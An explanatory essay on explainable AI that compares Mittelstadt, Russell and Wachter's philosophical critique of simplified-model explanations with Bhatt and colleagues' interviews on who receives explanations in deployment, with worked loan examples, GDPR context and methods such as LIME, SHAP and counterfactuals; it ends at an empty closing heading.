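# Explainability at ACM FAT*: Mittelstadt et al. (2019) and Bhatt et al. (2020)

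## Explaining black-box decisions: the terms and the two papers

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why a model produced the output it did. By 2020 it had a large literature and many methods. Two papers presented a year apart at ACM FAT* examined what this work was achieving. Mittelstadt et al. (2019) approached the question through philosophy, while Bhatt et al. (2020) asked organisations that used the methods.

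In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter compared what machine-learning researchers call an explanation with what philosophers and psychologists mean by the word. They concluded that most methods produce a simplified model of a complicated one, which is rarely what people want when they ask why a decision went against them. Mittelstadt and Wachter worked at the University of Oxford and Russell at the University of Surrey, and all three also belonged to the Alan Turing Institute in London.

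In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) studied who receives explanations once a model is in use. They interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that the explanations mostly went to the engineers who build the models. The ten authors came from universities, companies such as IBM and Baidu, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice for the industry.

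The first paper appeared in Atlanta in January 2019 and the second in Barcelona in January 2020, both at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. The conference began in 2018 as FAT*, joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019, and became ACM FAccT right after the Barcelona meeting, according to a historical note above its 2018 press release. The same venue therefore appears under both names.

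### Why people wanted explanations

By the late 2010s, lenders were using machine learning to predict whether borrowers would repay, and online platforms were using it to detect malicious reviews and violent images. Bhatt and colleagues collected cases of both. Such a model may hold millions of interdependent values, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to understand its full decision-making criteria. Its builders still want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, and the people affected by its decisions want to know whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time.

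Companies had meanwhile promised transparency in published AI principles. Bhatt and colleagues cite IBM's and Microsoft's, which name transparency as a core value and include some notion of explainability under it. A *transparency claim* is an organisation's statement that its system is explainable or transparent. Saying what would make such a claim true is much harder than making it, and both papers are relevant to that difficulty.

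The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which began to apply in 2018, contains three articles on what an organisation must tell people about its use of their data. Article 13 requires the organisation to provide this information when it collects data directly from the person. Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere and generally allows up to a month. Article 15 gives the person the right to request it. All three use the same wording to require that, where automated decision-making exists, the person receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for them.

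That was the wording when both papers appeared, and it leaves a good deal open. None of the three articles defines "meaningful". None makes clear whether "the logic involved" is the logic of the system in general or of the one decision that the person cares about. The duty is also narrower than it first looks, because the formula guarantees this information only for the automated decisions that Article 22 describes, chiefly those that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. On a plain reading, a loan officer who looks at a model's score and then makes up her own mind may fall outside it. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to lighten the duties under Article 13, but the three-way negotiations on the text had not begun by October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.)

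### The terms

A *black-box model* turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, either because the process is too complex or because the model's owner keeps it secret. The two causes need different remedies, since publishing the code of a very large model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model less complex.

Bhatt and colleagues use *explainability* to mean attempts to provide insight into a model's behaviour. *Transparency* means giving people, especially outsiders, relevant information about how a model works, for example by offering explanations, documenting the training procedure or releasing the code. Either is possible without the other, since a company can publish code that explains nothing to most of its customers, or produce excellent explanations and share them only within its engineering department.

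The two papers use the word "transparency" differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues call a model transparent if a person can understand how it works internally, and they contrast this with interpreting its behaviour after the fact. Bhatt and colleagues use the word more broadly. Their sense is better for judging transparency claims, since organisations that make such claims are usually talking about what they tell people.

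A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's output that someone produces afterwards, without changing the model. It may be a sentence, a picture with the decisive regions highlighted, or a set of similar past cases. Some models can be understood without one, such as a short list of yes-or-no rules that a person can read from top to bottom.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, such as a single refusal, while a *global explanation* accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. Many methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first, often a weighted sum of the inputs or a small tree of yes-or-no questions. If the simpler model only has to match the original near a single case, it is a *local approximation*.

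*Feature importance* is a score for how much each input, or feature, contributed to an output. Two families of methods for computing these scores come up often.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, is a local approximation. Suppose a platform's model has flagged a review as malicious. LIME makes many copies of the review with some words deleted, runs each copy through the model, and records how the output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to those results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Each word's weight in the sum is its importance score. LIME only has to run inputs through the model and read the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

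Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The method adds an applicant's features to the calculation one at a time and measures how far each one moves the prediction. That can depend on which features are already in, so the method averages over every possible order. Part of the appeal is that Shapley's is the only division that satisfies a short list of conditions one might want of a fair split. The drawback is that exact values take a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every feature and exceeds a million with twenty. Practical tools therefore estimate the values, and the best known is SHAP, from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee. When Bhatt and colleagues report that an organisation uses Shapley values, they mean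 estimates of this kind.

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this outcome and not that one?". One way to answer is with a *counterfactual explanation*, a changed input that would have produced a different output. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a person whom a model has rejected for a loan, and who learns that the loan would have gone through with $5,000 more in income. They also state the search for a counterfactual as a small optimisation problem. Given a model f and an input x, find the input c that

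minimises d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x),

where d measures the distance between two inputs. In words, find the smallest change that flips the decision. Somebody has to choose d, and the choice matters, because d determines whether $5,000 of extra income counts as a smaller change than, say, two more years in the same job.

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches how the model reached its output. Faithfulness is separate from readability. For example, a letter that attributes a refusal to low income is unfaithful if the model used the applicant's postcode instead, even if the letter is clear.

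It also matters who reads the explanation. An *affected person* is the person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant or the author of a deleted post. A *professional user* is someone who decides with a model's help, such as a loan officer or a content moderator. Bhatt and colleagues often write "end user", but its meaning shifts. In their abstract, they use it for people the model affects, while their later definition also includes anyone who makes a decision based on the model's output. Under that definition, a loan officer and an applicant can both be end users, although they want different things from an explanation.

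In a hypothetical example, a lender approves an application if income is at least 40, or if income is at least 30 and debts are at most 5, all in thousands. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 32 and debts of 8. The rule is short enough to check by hand, but the lender keeps it secret, so it is a black box to the applicant.

### The legal argument is in other papers

The 2019 paper draws almost entirely on philosophy and psychology, and mentions the GDPR only in the titles of works it cites. People commonly describe it as partly a work of legal analysis. The mistake is understandable, because Wachter and Mittelstadt were already well known for their work on the GDPR, and the introduction lists law first among the "explanation sciences", before cognitive science, philosophy and the social sciences.

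Its only remark on legal compliance is that explanations can be necessary for it, citing Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. That report, by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked mainly at American law and examined what courts and agencies want when they demand an explanation from a person. It found little consistency in when the law requires an explanation, but a fair amount in the form the explanation should take. A useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Feature importance methods try to answer the first question and counterfactuals answer the second, so these technical methods are at least aimed at information that courts and agencies ask for.

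The legal argument proper began in 2017, when two of the three authors, Wachter and Mittelstadt, wrote *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They argued that the GDPR does not entitle anyone to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but it was dropped in the final negotiations. On their reading, people have only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general.

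Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They granted that no provision is called a "right to explanation" but argued that the right is not illusory, and they looked for it in Articles 13 to 15. The disagreement was largely about what the phrase "meaningful information" requires, and it was still unresolved when the two conference papers appeared.

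The other legal paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), has the same three authors as the 2019 one, and many people cite it by its journal date of 2018. It proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions whether or not the law requires it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that an explanation should help a person understand the decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time, and that none of these aims requires revealing a model's internal logic, which companies often want to protect as a trade secret. They conceded that the smallest change that would produce a different decision is not always the most helpful one to hear about, since some facts about a person are hard or impossible to alter.

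The 2019 paper recommends contrastive explanations over simplified models, and one of the two methods it puts forward is its authors' own. The argument for the recommendation therefore deserves some care, though this is no reason to dismiss it.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mittelstadt and colleagues offer an argument, which has the advantage that it can apply to a whole class of methods at once. Any method that works by imitating a model near one case has certain limits because of how it is built, no matter who uses it or how well. But an argument cannot establish how many organisations run into those limits, or whether anyone is worse off as a result.

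Interviews are better suited to questions about practice. Bhatt and colleagues could find out which methods organisations use, who sees the results and what prevents organisations from sharing them more widely. But their findings depended on who agreed to talk and what those people chose to say. An interview with an engineer also cannot settle whether a refused applicant would have understood an explanation if the lender had sent one.

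Experiments can distinguish a faithful explanation from one that merely persuades. Researchers can give people explanations and measure what they understand or do differently, or test an explanation method on a model whose workings are already known. The results come from particular tasks and participants, though. For example, a volunteer judging a made-up loan has less at stake than a real applicant.

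A court ruling, such as the 2025 European ruling on the GDPR's phrase, has a different kind of authority because it establishes what an organisation owes the person who asks. It can turn a vague transparency claim into an enforceable duty. Whether the available methods can fulfil that duty is a technical question that judges must rely on others to answer.

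## Are simplified models explanations? The argument of Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter

Mittelstadt and colleagues begin by noting that most explanation methods fit a simple model to a complicated one. Scientists also use simplified models, which are reliable only within certain limits, and someone who doesn't know those limits can easily draw false conclusions. Research on how people explain things to each other suggests that a person who asks "why?" wants to know why one outcome occurred instead of another, to hear one or two selected causes, and to have a chance to reply. A simplified model supplies none of these directly. They conclude that the field should build interactive, contrastive methods that help people contest decisions.

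The paper supports its argument about simple models with mathematics and worked examples, and its argument about what people want with a review of other people's research. Its recommendation depends on both arguments.

### Simple models and their limits

The paper's main comparison for simplified models is Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Satellite positioning would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Physicists know these limits and use Newtonian physics anyway, in line with the statistician George Box's maxim that "all models are wrong, but some are useful". Mittelstadt and colleagues object that explainable AI researchers produce models of this kind and call them explanations, which suggests that they give reliable knowledge of how the complex model works.

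Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter borrow terms for this problem from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A positive analogy is a property that the model is known to share with the thing it represents, a negative analogy is one that it is known not to share, and a neutral analogy is one that nobody has checked. The hypothetical lender requires an income of at least 40, or at least 30 with debts of at most 5, and it refused an applicant with an income of 32 and debts of 8. A simple model fitted near her case might show that lower debts help. For incomes between 30 and 40 that is a positive analogy, because cutting debts to 5 does bring approval. Below 30 it is a negative analogy, because debts make no difference there. If nobody has compared the simple model with the lender's rule for some other group of applicants, the analogy is neutral for them. An applicant who is told only that lower debts help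 cannot know which applicants this is true for.

The lender also cannot simply fit a better approximation, because simplicity, accuracy and the size of the domain trade off against each other. "Lower debts help" is simple, and it is accurate for incomes between 30 and 40, but it is often false across all applicants. Adding enough conditions to make it true for everyone would end up reproducing the lender's whole rule. That is easy when the rule is one sentence long, but hopeless for a very complex model.

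### What a single score leaves out

The paper takes an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller that shows two things a weighted sum cannot express, because it gives each input a single score. Someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If she learns that it has three wings, she still thinks it is a bee, since it has probably lost one. If she learns that it has two, she may decide that it is a fly. The effect of a change in the number of wings is therefore not proportional to the size of the change. She would also call the creature a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so the effect of each number depends on the other.

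The loan example has both problems. Raising the applicant's income from 32 to 35 doesn't change the decision, but raising it to 45 brings approval. The effect of income also depends on debts, since with debts of 5 her income of 32 would have been enough.

One way to avoid this problem is to measure only the effect of a very small change, known as the gradient. The gradient is well defined, but Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that it describes a domain of size zero and can be very unstable. It is useless in the loan example because a tiny change in income or debts leaves the refusal in place, so both inputs would score zero.

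LIME instead switches each input on or off, for example by deleting words from a review. But it can't delete an applicant's income, so it has to substitute another valid income, and it is unclear which. Images raise the same problem. If the substitute is plain grey, grey areas appear to have no effect on the model. If it is a blurred copy of the image, only fine texture appears to matter, even if the model also uses colour.

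Then someone has to choose which cases the sum should fit best. With d on/off inputs there are 2^d combinations, but a weighted sum has only d + 1 adjustable numbers (one weight per input and a constant), so in general it can match only d + 1 combinations exactly. For ten inputs that is 11 out of 1,024. LIME gives more weight to combinations close to the original, and SHAP averages over all of them. DeepLift, a method for neural networks, fits only changes to a single input of the original. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, none of these choices is better than the others in advance.

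The loan example can be worked by hand. A refusal counts as 0 and an approval as 1, and the applicant is compared with someone who has an income of 45 and debts of 5. Changing only her income to 45 raises the output from 0 to 1, as does changing only her debts to 5. Changing both also gives 1, although the two separate effects add up to 2. Each weighting deals with this mismatch differently.

| Comparison applicant | Weighting | Income score | Debt score |
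|---|---|---|---|
| Income 45, debts 5 | As in DeepLift | 1 | 1 |
| Income 45, debts 5 | As in SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income 45, debts 5 | As in LIME | between 0.5 and 1 | between 0.5 and 1 |
| Income 35, debts 5 | Any of the three | 0 | 1 |

The importance of income runs from 0 to 1 although the rule and the applicant stay the same. None of these scores is a miscalculation, but an applicant who reads "income: 0.5" cannot tell what comparison produced it. (Later experiments measured how often such methods disagree on real models.)

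### What people ask for when they ask why

The paper relies on Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), for its psychology. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) says the review covered more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and describes contrast as perhaps the review's most important finding. People mostly ask why one thing happened instead of another, often because they expected the other. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a company that hires someone. Her decision to apply was one of the causes, but she would also have had to apply to be rejected, so an answer to "why hire her rather than turn her down?" can leave it out. Contrast therefore makes explanations shorter, though Miller's review also found evidence that people prefer contrastive explanations for reasons other than brevity.

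Explanations between people are also selective. People don't expect to hear every cause of an event, and a good explainer picks one or two that suit what the listener already knows and wants to find out. Ranking causes by statistical weight may produce a different selection. Finally, explanations are social. The explainer adapts them to the particular listener, who can ask further questions.

This research is about how people explain things to each other, and Mittelstadt and colleagues infer that software should explain things the same way. The inference is reasonable, but their paper doesn't test it. They also report that Miller and two co-authors checked a reading list on explainable AI and found that none of its papers used social-science work on explanation. This is good evidence that the field had ignored the research, but weaker evidence that using it would have produced better tools.

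In practice, the right answer also depends on which contrast the person has in mind. If the refused applicant is thinking of a colleague who got a loan with the same income and debts of 4, the answer is her debts. If she is thinking of her sister, who got one with the same debts and an income of 42, the answer is her income. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg acknowledge in *Explainable AI* (2017) that getting people to state their contrast may not be easy. A system that has to guess may answer a question the person did not ask.

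The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben raises a more basic objection. He doubts that causal explanations are inevitably contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories could account for this if they were. Mittelstadt and colleagues report his view without trying to refute it. They don't really need to, since they argue that contrastive explanations are useful and easier to produce than complete ones, which could be true even if Ruben is right.

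### Computing a counterfactual

The paper puts forward two existing methods. One, by Martens and Provost, finds the words that would have to disappear from a website before a model stopped classifying it as pornographic. The other is the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues, which suits numerical data such as income. They write the search for the smallest change that flips the decision as a single expression:

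min over c, max over λ, of λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x).

As in the earlier formula, x is the person's data, c the altered data, f the model and d the distance between x and c. T is the output the person wanted. The squared term is zero when c achieves T and positive otherwise, and λ sets how much weight that term gets. Because λ can grow without limit, any c that does not achieve T eventually gives a larger total than one that does, so the c that minimises the total is the one nearest to x that achieves T. In practice, Wachter and colleagues raise λ in steps until the output is close enough to T.

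For the loan, let T be 1 and let d be the total change in thousands. Leaving the application unchanged gives an objective of λ, cutting debts to 5,000 gives 3, and raising income to 40,000 gives 8. While λ is below 3, changing nothing gives the lowest value. Once λ passes 3, the debt cut does, and the lender can write, "With debts of 5,000 you would have been approved."

That statement is exactly true, and it doesn't rely on a fitted approximation whose limits the applicant would need to know. Mittelstadt and colleagues claim this as the main advantage of the approach. But the statement is true of only one case, and a person with an income of 28 who followed the same advice would still be refused. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that a single alternative case may be irrelevant to what the recipient wants to know, such as whether the decision was justified.

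Raising income to 40 is an equally true counterfactual, and the lender's letter omits it only because of how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation). If that figure were 10 for income and 2 for debts, the scaled change would be 0.8 for income and 1.5 for debts, and the lender would recommend a higher income.

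Their experiment shows how much the result can depend on the scale. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. For a student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. After they rescaled the features, the answer was a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

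### Can a false model give understanding?

Several philosophers have defended simplified models. Páez replied directly to the paper in 2019 in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, making the same comparison with scientific models but taking it as a point in favour of simplified models. Traditional accounts require an explanation to be true, and he argues that nobody can give a true causal explanation of a black-box model's decision. He therefore proposes aiming for understanding, which a partly false model can still provide. An underground map, for example, distorts distances and the paths of tunnels, and these distortions help passengers understand the network.

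Páez also attacks the remedy. He argues that a contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" with a fact, whereas a counterfactual is a hypothetical statement about what would have changed the outcome, and so isn't an explanation. In the loan case this difference is small, because the applicant learns from "with debts of 5,000 you would have been approved" that her debts were too high for her income. His more damaging objection is that trying out inputs and watching the outputs supports only weak generalisations, and that real understanding of a decision requires some understanding of the model behind it. The applicant would need to know the rule, not just the counterfactual, to work out what would happen if her income fell to 28.

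Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood is not in itself a problem. On the theory of idealisation that Sullivan adopts, a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, which is acceptable at low pressure and high temperature, where their interactions hardly affect the result. By contrast, a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution assumed that emissions from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

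According to Sullivan's summary, Fleisher argued that feature importance methods are idealisations of this kind, since they simplify, identify the factors that make a difference and focus on one causal pattern. Sullivan replies that the methods may aim at this without achieving it. One of her proposed tests is to remove the inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the model's decision stays the same. In the loan example, income scores zero when the comparison income is 35, yet changing income to 45 reverses the refusal, which shows how an explanation can fail. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often risk failing such standards.

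Counterfactuals do little better in Sullivan's analysis, for a different reason. Changing one thing in a person's life tends to change others, so a counterfactual meant as advice has to be right about the world as well as the model. Most methods do not model these knock-on changes. Sullivan's assessment is qualitative and takes one theory of idealisation as a working hypothesis, so both groups of methods might fare better under another theory.

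The disagreement with the 2019 paper is smaller than it looks. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that approximations can explain if their limits are "clearly documented and understood by recipients". They add that a well-understood approximation can offer more than an explanation of a single decision, because an expert can use it to explore many "what if" questions. Their conclusion calls for reliable methods of both kinds. Páez requires full disclosure of simplified models' limitations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sets a similar condition for scientific research, where approximations can justify claims within stated and tested limits. Refused applicants, unlike scientists, usually can't test those limits, so the original objection still mostly holds for affected people even if the defenders are right about science.

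### What a counterfactual can hide

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) give the most detailed criticism of the remedy in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They argue that a counterfactual depends on choices the recipient never sees, although it looks mechanical. Telling someone to raise his income assumes that his income can change while everything else stays the same. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero, and a lender that also counts this may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise instead, he may need less extra income than the letter stated, because his length of employment will have grown in the meantime.

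Other assumptions concern the rest of the applicant's life and the lender's model. Advice to stay longer in a job is bad for someone who needs to leave it for better health insurance. Lenders also routinely retrain their models, so a person may make every change the letter recommended and find that the criteria have changed. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. Loans also come with interest rates, so a lender that explains how to qualify for one has to pick a rate. Barocas and colleagues note that it could pick the rate that earns it the most.

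Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which would give the applicant more choice. But each one reveals part of the model. In the loan example, the two counterfactuals reveal two of the rule's three thresholds, the debt limit of 5 and the income of 40. A lender that adopted the method to protect a trade secret therefore has a reason to offer only one.

Discrimination is a harder problem. Suppose that the lender allowed debts of 10 to most applicants with her income but only 5 to members of one ethnic group. It could send a member of that group the same letter about cutting her debts to 5. The letter would be true, and she would have no reason to suspect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that doesn't change it is no evidence that race had no effect.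 In their law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race and those for white students did not, which exposed a bias in the network. A lender that wanted only changes its customers could make would filter out such results.

American credit law takes another approach and requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. These reasons are often vague, such as "length of employment", and need not state what would have to change. But Barocas and colleagues observe that they serve a different purpose, which is to let people know what counted against them, including things they cannot change. Someone who wants to challenge a decision may need that more than advice on how to satisfy the lender next time.

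Mittelstadt and colleagues recognize part of this danger. An explainer who wants to create trust may select an explanation that discourages the recipient from questioning the decision, or may attribute the decision to an acceptable-looking proxy for a legally protected factor. The paper proposes a dialogue in which the recipient can dispute the reasons, with records kept for later audit. However, each of the two methods it puts forward only returns an altered case, without any dialogue. The methods are contrastive and selective, but they do not implement the social part of the proposal, which is meant to guard against manipulation.

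The argument also doesn't establish how often people are misled. The paper includes no user study, although Sullivan cites it as having found that users considered LIME and SHAP unintuitive. If only the engineers who built the model see a local approximation, misunderstandings may be rare, and the refused applicant's complaint is instead that she received no explanation at all.

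## Who receives explanations in practice? The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues

The limits of simplified models matter most to refused loan applicants if lenders send them such models as explanations. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed organisations about who received their explanations. The recipients were mostly the engineers who had built the models, and they used the explanations to look for faults.

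### Whom they interviewed

Fiddler Labs, a company that sells tools for monitoring and explaining models, led about twenty of the interviews. These were hour-long conversations with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explainability tools. The interviewers asked what the teams used machine learning for, how they developed models, what they found difficult, and whether explainability would help.

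The main evidence comes from about thirty other people at about twenty organisations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI. Around half were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who talked about their consulting work for industry. Roughly half of the organisations were companies, and the others were academic or non-profit. The interviews lasted from thirty minutes to two hours. The interviewers asked whether the organisation used explanations, of what type, for whom and in what setting, and how it decided when to use them.

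The data scientists without explainability tools mostly wanted help with their own work. They wanted to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, or whether five features might do as well as sixty. They also wanted a warning when incoming data began to drift from the training data, and those in finance had to get every model through an internal audit. Some also wanted to explain decisions to customers. One company needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another wanted to use explanations to answer complaints.

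### Where the explanations went

At the organisations that used explanations, engineers were the most common recipients, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Feature importance was the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying global explanations, although some had studied them. But Bhatt and colleagues chose to focus on local explanations, so their interviews are weaker evidence about global ones.

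They list eight selected uses:

| What the model does | Technique | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Assesses insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Detects malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
| Guides cash distribution | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Detects smiles | Feature importance | Engineers |
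| Labels posts as positive or negative | Feature importance | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Handles Medicare applications | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Detects objects in images | Smallest change that evades detection | Quality-assurance engineers |

Engineers receive the explanations in five of these uses and professional users in three. This split depends on which uses are listed, since a poster by Bhatt and colleagues on the same interviews lists only six, three for each group. Affected persons receive no explanations in either list.

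The organisations judged all eight uses by mathematical criteria, such as whether the importance scores add up to the model's output. None of the listed criteria concerns whether the recipient understood the explanation or made a better decision because of it.

### Credit, Medicare and car insurance

An organisation the paper calls Organisation A helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. An institution's data scientists train a model, and its risk analysts stress-test it. Before launch, the analysts also review Shapley values to check that the model relies on the features a person would use. Loan officers also have access to these values, and customer support staff can turn them into a sentence such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", followed by the direction of the effect.

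The percentage is the feature's share of the sum of all the scores, ignoring their signs. If age scores 0.22, debts 0.08 and income −0.10, the sizes add up to 0.40, and 0.22 is 55% of that. A customer who hears this figure doesn't learn that her income counted in the opposite direction, what the method compared her with, or what she could change.

The account of this case is not entirely consistent. Support staff "can" use the scores with customers, but customers do not yet receive them as reasons for a decision, and Organisation A only hopes to provide them eventually. Presumably the institutions could pass the scores on but did not routinely do so.

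Organisation A preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's results often clashed with human intuition. The choice may have been sound, since Bhatt and colleagues cite research that traces LIME's instability to its random sampling. But intuition is a poor test of faithfulness. An explanation can look strange because the model is doing something strange, which the analysts especially need to know about.

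Organisation C worked on applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. It hoped to flag errors in an application and tell the applicant how to correct them, which is the kind of advice counterfactuals are meant to give. In the list of uses, however, the recipients are engineers. They average the distance between applications and their counterfactuals and use the result as a robustness score to help them choose between models. A model is more robust if larger changes are needed to flip its decisions.

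Some of the counterfactuals described changes that nobody could make. Organisation C dealt with this by using the training data to guide the search and letting domain experts set constraints. It also found that its clients ideally wanted an explainability score, so it developed one for comparing models. This score may help a buyer, but it doesn't tell applicants what they could change.

Organisation F, in car insurance, came closest to designing an explanation around the customer. It wanted to show drivers how it had priced people like them, by finding the past drivers who had most affected the model's prediction. It used influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on one case would change if a training example counted slightly more:

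influence of z on x = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here x is the customer, z is a past driver and L is the model's error. Each gradient ∇L describes how the error on that person responds to small changes in the model's parameters. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Computing with it took too long for Organisation F to give customers an answer.

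The calculation was slow, and many of the drivers it picked out were outliers who influenced the predictions for everyone. This can happen because a past driver whom the model fits badly tends to have a large gradient, whichever customer is asking. Someone who wanted to see how the insurer treated similar drivers would have learned about a few very unusual ones instead. Over half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding influential training examples, but only one had deployed them.

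### Why the explanations stayed inside

Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. Organisations generally treat the judgement of domain experts as the standard for a good explanation, and the methods often produce explanations that don't match the experts' understanding. Some organisations therefore have an expert check each explanation before a user sees it, which is slow and expensive when there are many decisions to explain.

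Part of the disagreement comes from spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data without a causal basis. Organisation B, which analyses video of people driving, trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. An explanation showed that the second model also used the mouth, since people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The explanation was useful because it revealed this fault.

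The experts' distrust is therefore an ambiguous reason for withholding explanations. Withholding an unfaithful explanation protects the applicant from a false account. But if the explanation is faithful and the model relies on a spurious correlation, withholding it deprives her of information she would need to contest the decision. The interviews don't show how often either happened.

The other obstacles were more technical. Besides the delay at Organisation F, plausible counterfactuals were hard to find. Many tools make crude approximations or return the nearest training case with a different outcome. A loan applicant would then be given another borrower as an example to follow, even if the applicant could never resemble that person. Three organisations also mentioned privacy, because outsiders can sometimes use explanations to learn about the model or the people in its training data.

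Some organisations had no clear purpose for explanations. A research scientist felt that "higher-ups" had strongly advised and marketed explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a checkbox. Such an organisation could claim to use explainable AI without deciding who should understand what.

### Deciding whom an explanation is for

Bhatt and colleagues propose that before choosing a technique, an organisation should identify the people who will receive the explanation and ask them what they would need to understand, trust or contest a prediction. It should also find out how they will use the explanation. They may only want to check a single result, or they may want to give feedback that changes the model. Once the goals are clear, the organisation should consult the same people again.

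A lender that followed this procedure would probably find that a loan officer wants to know when to overrule the model, while an applicant wants to know whether the refusal was fair. Bhatt and colleagues did not test the framework, and it offers little guidance for conflicts between recipients, such as when an applicant asks for details the lender considers a trade secret.

*Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Andrus, Bhatt and Xiang, 2020) describes a workshop that the Partnership on AI held in February 2020 to follow up the interviews. The 33 participants were 15 people in machine-learning development, 9 policymakers, 6 legal experts and 3 designers. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) opens its account of the workshop by stating that explainable machine learning does not currently serve the goal of transparency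 for outsiders. The paper bases this claim on the interview study, so it does not independently confirm that study's findings.

In the discussion, one group considered a tool for screening apartment rental applications. Participants expected that brokers and well-informed applicants would use its explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would remain stuck in cycles of rejection. Giving everyone an explanation may therefore help some people much more than others. In healthcare, participants thought that privacy rules made explanations based on training data unlikely, which would rule out Organisation F's approach there even if it were fast.

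### How much the interviews can support

Bhatt and colleagues' main finding is about a majority of deployments, but they don't report how many deployments there were or how many gave explanations to each group. In their conference slides, they go further and describe the recipients as "almost exclusively" engineers, which is hard to reconcile with three professional uses out of eight. The finding may also be based on well under thirty deployments, since several interviewees could come from one organisation and some were professors describing work for others.

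The paper's use of "end user" shifts. Its claim that organisations do not show feature importance to end users is consistent with its own list only if the term means the people affected, and not loan officers.

The sample was not random, and some of the authors had a commercial or professional interest in the subject. Ankur Taly worked at Fiddler Labs and Joydeep Ghosh at CognitiveScale, and both companies sold explanation tools. Ghosh and another author, Shubham Sharma, had helped invent the counterfactual method that Organisation C adapted. These interests are a reason for caution about the reported interest in counterfactuals, and about the answers data scientists gave when a vendor asked whether explainability would help them.

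These interests are less of a problem for the main finding, because they gave interviewees more reason to overstate than to understate how often affected persons received explanations. Companies that sell explanations would presumably like to report that the public benefits from them. Members of the Partnership on AI had joined an organisation devoted to good practice, and executives and engineers had little reason to hide explanations they were already giving to customers. If affected persons rarely received explanations even from these organisations, they are unlikely to have commonly received them elsewhere.

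That inference has an exception, because American credit law already requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The sample was drawn mainly from one non-profit's members and may have missed lenders with established procedures for doing so. Bhatt and colleagues also did not interview affected people as such, so their study can show that organisations had not found a way to explain decisions to applicants, but not which explanations applicants would have wanted.

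### What later interviews found

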